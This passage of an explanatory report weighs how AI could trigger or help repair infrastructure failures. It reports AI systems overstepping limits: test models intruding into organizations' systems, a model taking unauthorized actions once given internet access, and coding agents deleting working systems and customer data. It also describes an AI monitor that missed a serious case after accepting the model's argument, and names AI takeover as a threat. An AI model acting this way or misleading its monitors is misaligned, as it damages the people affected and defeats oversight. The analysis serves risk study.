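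Victims may not notice intrusions either. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not detected theirs. However, these models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, and Anthropic reports that those safeguards would have blocked the three intrusions it found first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which a model took a series of unauthorized actions after a British government institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

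Coding agents have come closer to causing real outages, but the best-known case is disputed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, Amazon engineers reportedly let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes in December 2025, and it deleted and recreated part of a working system. A service that helps customers track their cloud costs then failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon blames a user error in setting access permissions, not AI, and argues that any other tool could have caused the same problem. The Decoder reports that a senior employee described at least two outages that occurred after engineers let an agent work without intervention. Amazon denies that a second one affected its cloud business.

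The accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro made the change, and excessive permissions are what the July 2028 scenario requires. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to working systems.

| | Amazon's cost-tracking service, December 2025 | Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Users of one service in one of 39 regions | A small number of organizations, and the owners of 15 systems that ran the package |
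| Duration | About 13 hours | 10 to 34 hours of activity per run |
| Services lost | Cost reports | None reported |
| Deaths | None reported | None reported |
| What ended it | Amazon restored the service | The runs ended or the model stopped, and the registry removed the package |

Smaller companies have less protection. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the founder of PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds and blamed a coding agent. Many people online blamed the founder instead. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI-written code. That figure suggests such outages are common but doesn't measure their size. In the cases with published details, the damage stayed within one company or a handful, and none cut off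 electricity, transport or payments.

### Two slower routes to catastrophe

The July 2028 cascade takes days and strikes a society that can still repair things. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI might weaken that ability first. It contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The accumulative catastrophe resembles synchronous failure, with AI adding to the slow stresses.

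Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and household devices have become tools for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

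This scenario covers the loss of outside help, which the July 2028 story leaves out. But it doesn't fit the theory well. In the theory, a modest shock can bring down a weakened society, whereas a simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Causing such a blackout would also be far harder than carrying out any of the attacks on Ukraine's grid so far.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. However, most countries kept their electricity and water running throughout the pandemic, so it is stronger evidence that a crisis can spread fast than that societies can't recover from one. She also answers the objection that the theory is too complex to use, arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor how harms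 build up. She accepts that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another worse, and the result could be a catastrophe. Accidents are one of the harms. Bales points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more damage, if each mistake brought down a whole connected system. For example, if accidents became half as frequent but ten times as large, the expected damage would be five times as great:

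0.5 × 10 = 5

Bales explains the second claim by describing how a society could lose its ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, false information could keep people from agreeing on what to do, and rich people might not act because they could protect themselves. Repeated emergencies could also exhaust institutions, as the pandemic exhausted Britain's health services, leaving them with little spare capacity. An infrastructure cascade would take longer to repair if engineers were already dealing with constant cyberattacks.

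Infrastructure matters less to the outcomes Bales considers than to Kasirzadeh's. Extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control over society, and an AI takeover could all happen while every power station was working. Neither paper estimates a probability, and Bales sets AI's benefits aside because the aim is only to show that the danger deserves study. Slow harms also give people years to respond, though Bales would reply that people may be less able to act by then.

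### Agents that find faults and restore services

AI could end the July 2028 cascade at its first step. An agent at the original provider might find the bug and reverse it before other companies had moved much of their work. For later steps, Darius and colleagues describe agents that would spot overloaded power lines, shift reserve power to where it was needed and distinguish technical faults from cyberattacks. In the scenario, the cloud firms' agents fail to make that distinction. Bales also acknowledges that AI in infrastructure and government might increase a state's ability to cope.

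The evidence is best for finding problems. Anthropic used AI to search its 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents within a day of starting. If a person needed ten minutes to read each record, the same search would have taken:

141,006 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 23,500 hours

That is almost 12 years of full-time work. A later search covered about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search had missed the fourth because it overlooked a whole set of records. One of Anthropic's newer AI monitors also failed to flag the most serious case, because it accepted the model's argument that the targets were not real. An AI monitor can therefore share the weaknesses of the agent it watches.

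AI can also repair software. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers planted in widely used programs and correctly fixed 43. These were small, well-defined faults, which are easier to repair than a failed network whose parts all react to one another.

Automation has a good record of restoring electricity after local faults. Many power companies have switches that isolate a damaged section of line and reroute power to other customers. The US Department of Energy found in 2014 that such systems had reduced the number of customers who lost power in a fault by up to 45%. Most of them follow fixed rules and do not use AI. There is much less evidence that AI shortens recovery from a large blackout. For example, the restoration software that Britain's grid operator is introducing has not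 yet been used in a national blackout.

AI might save the most time in an outage by finding the cause, which took more than half of the 26-hour Rogers outage. An AI system could have compared that night's changes with the error logs in minutes. It would have needed only permission to read them and a connection that did not depend on the failed network.

Letting an agent make the repair is riskier, because the access it needs to fix a network would also let it break the network. An AI system could propose a repair and test it on a copy of the network, then leave an engineer to apply it. Waiting for the engineer would add some minutes to an outage that might otherwise last all day. This process would be too slow for a cascade like Iberia's, where relays following fixed rules stopped the spread at the French border.
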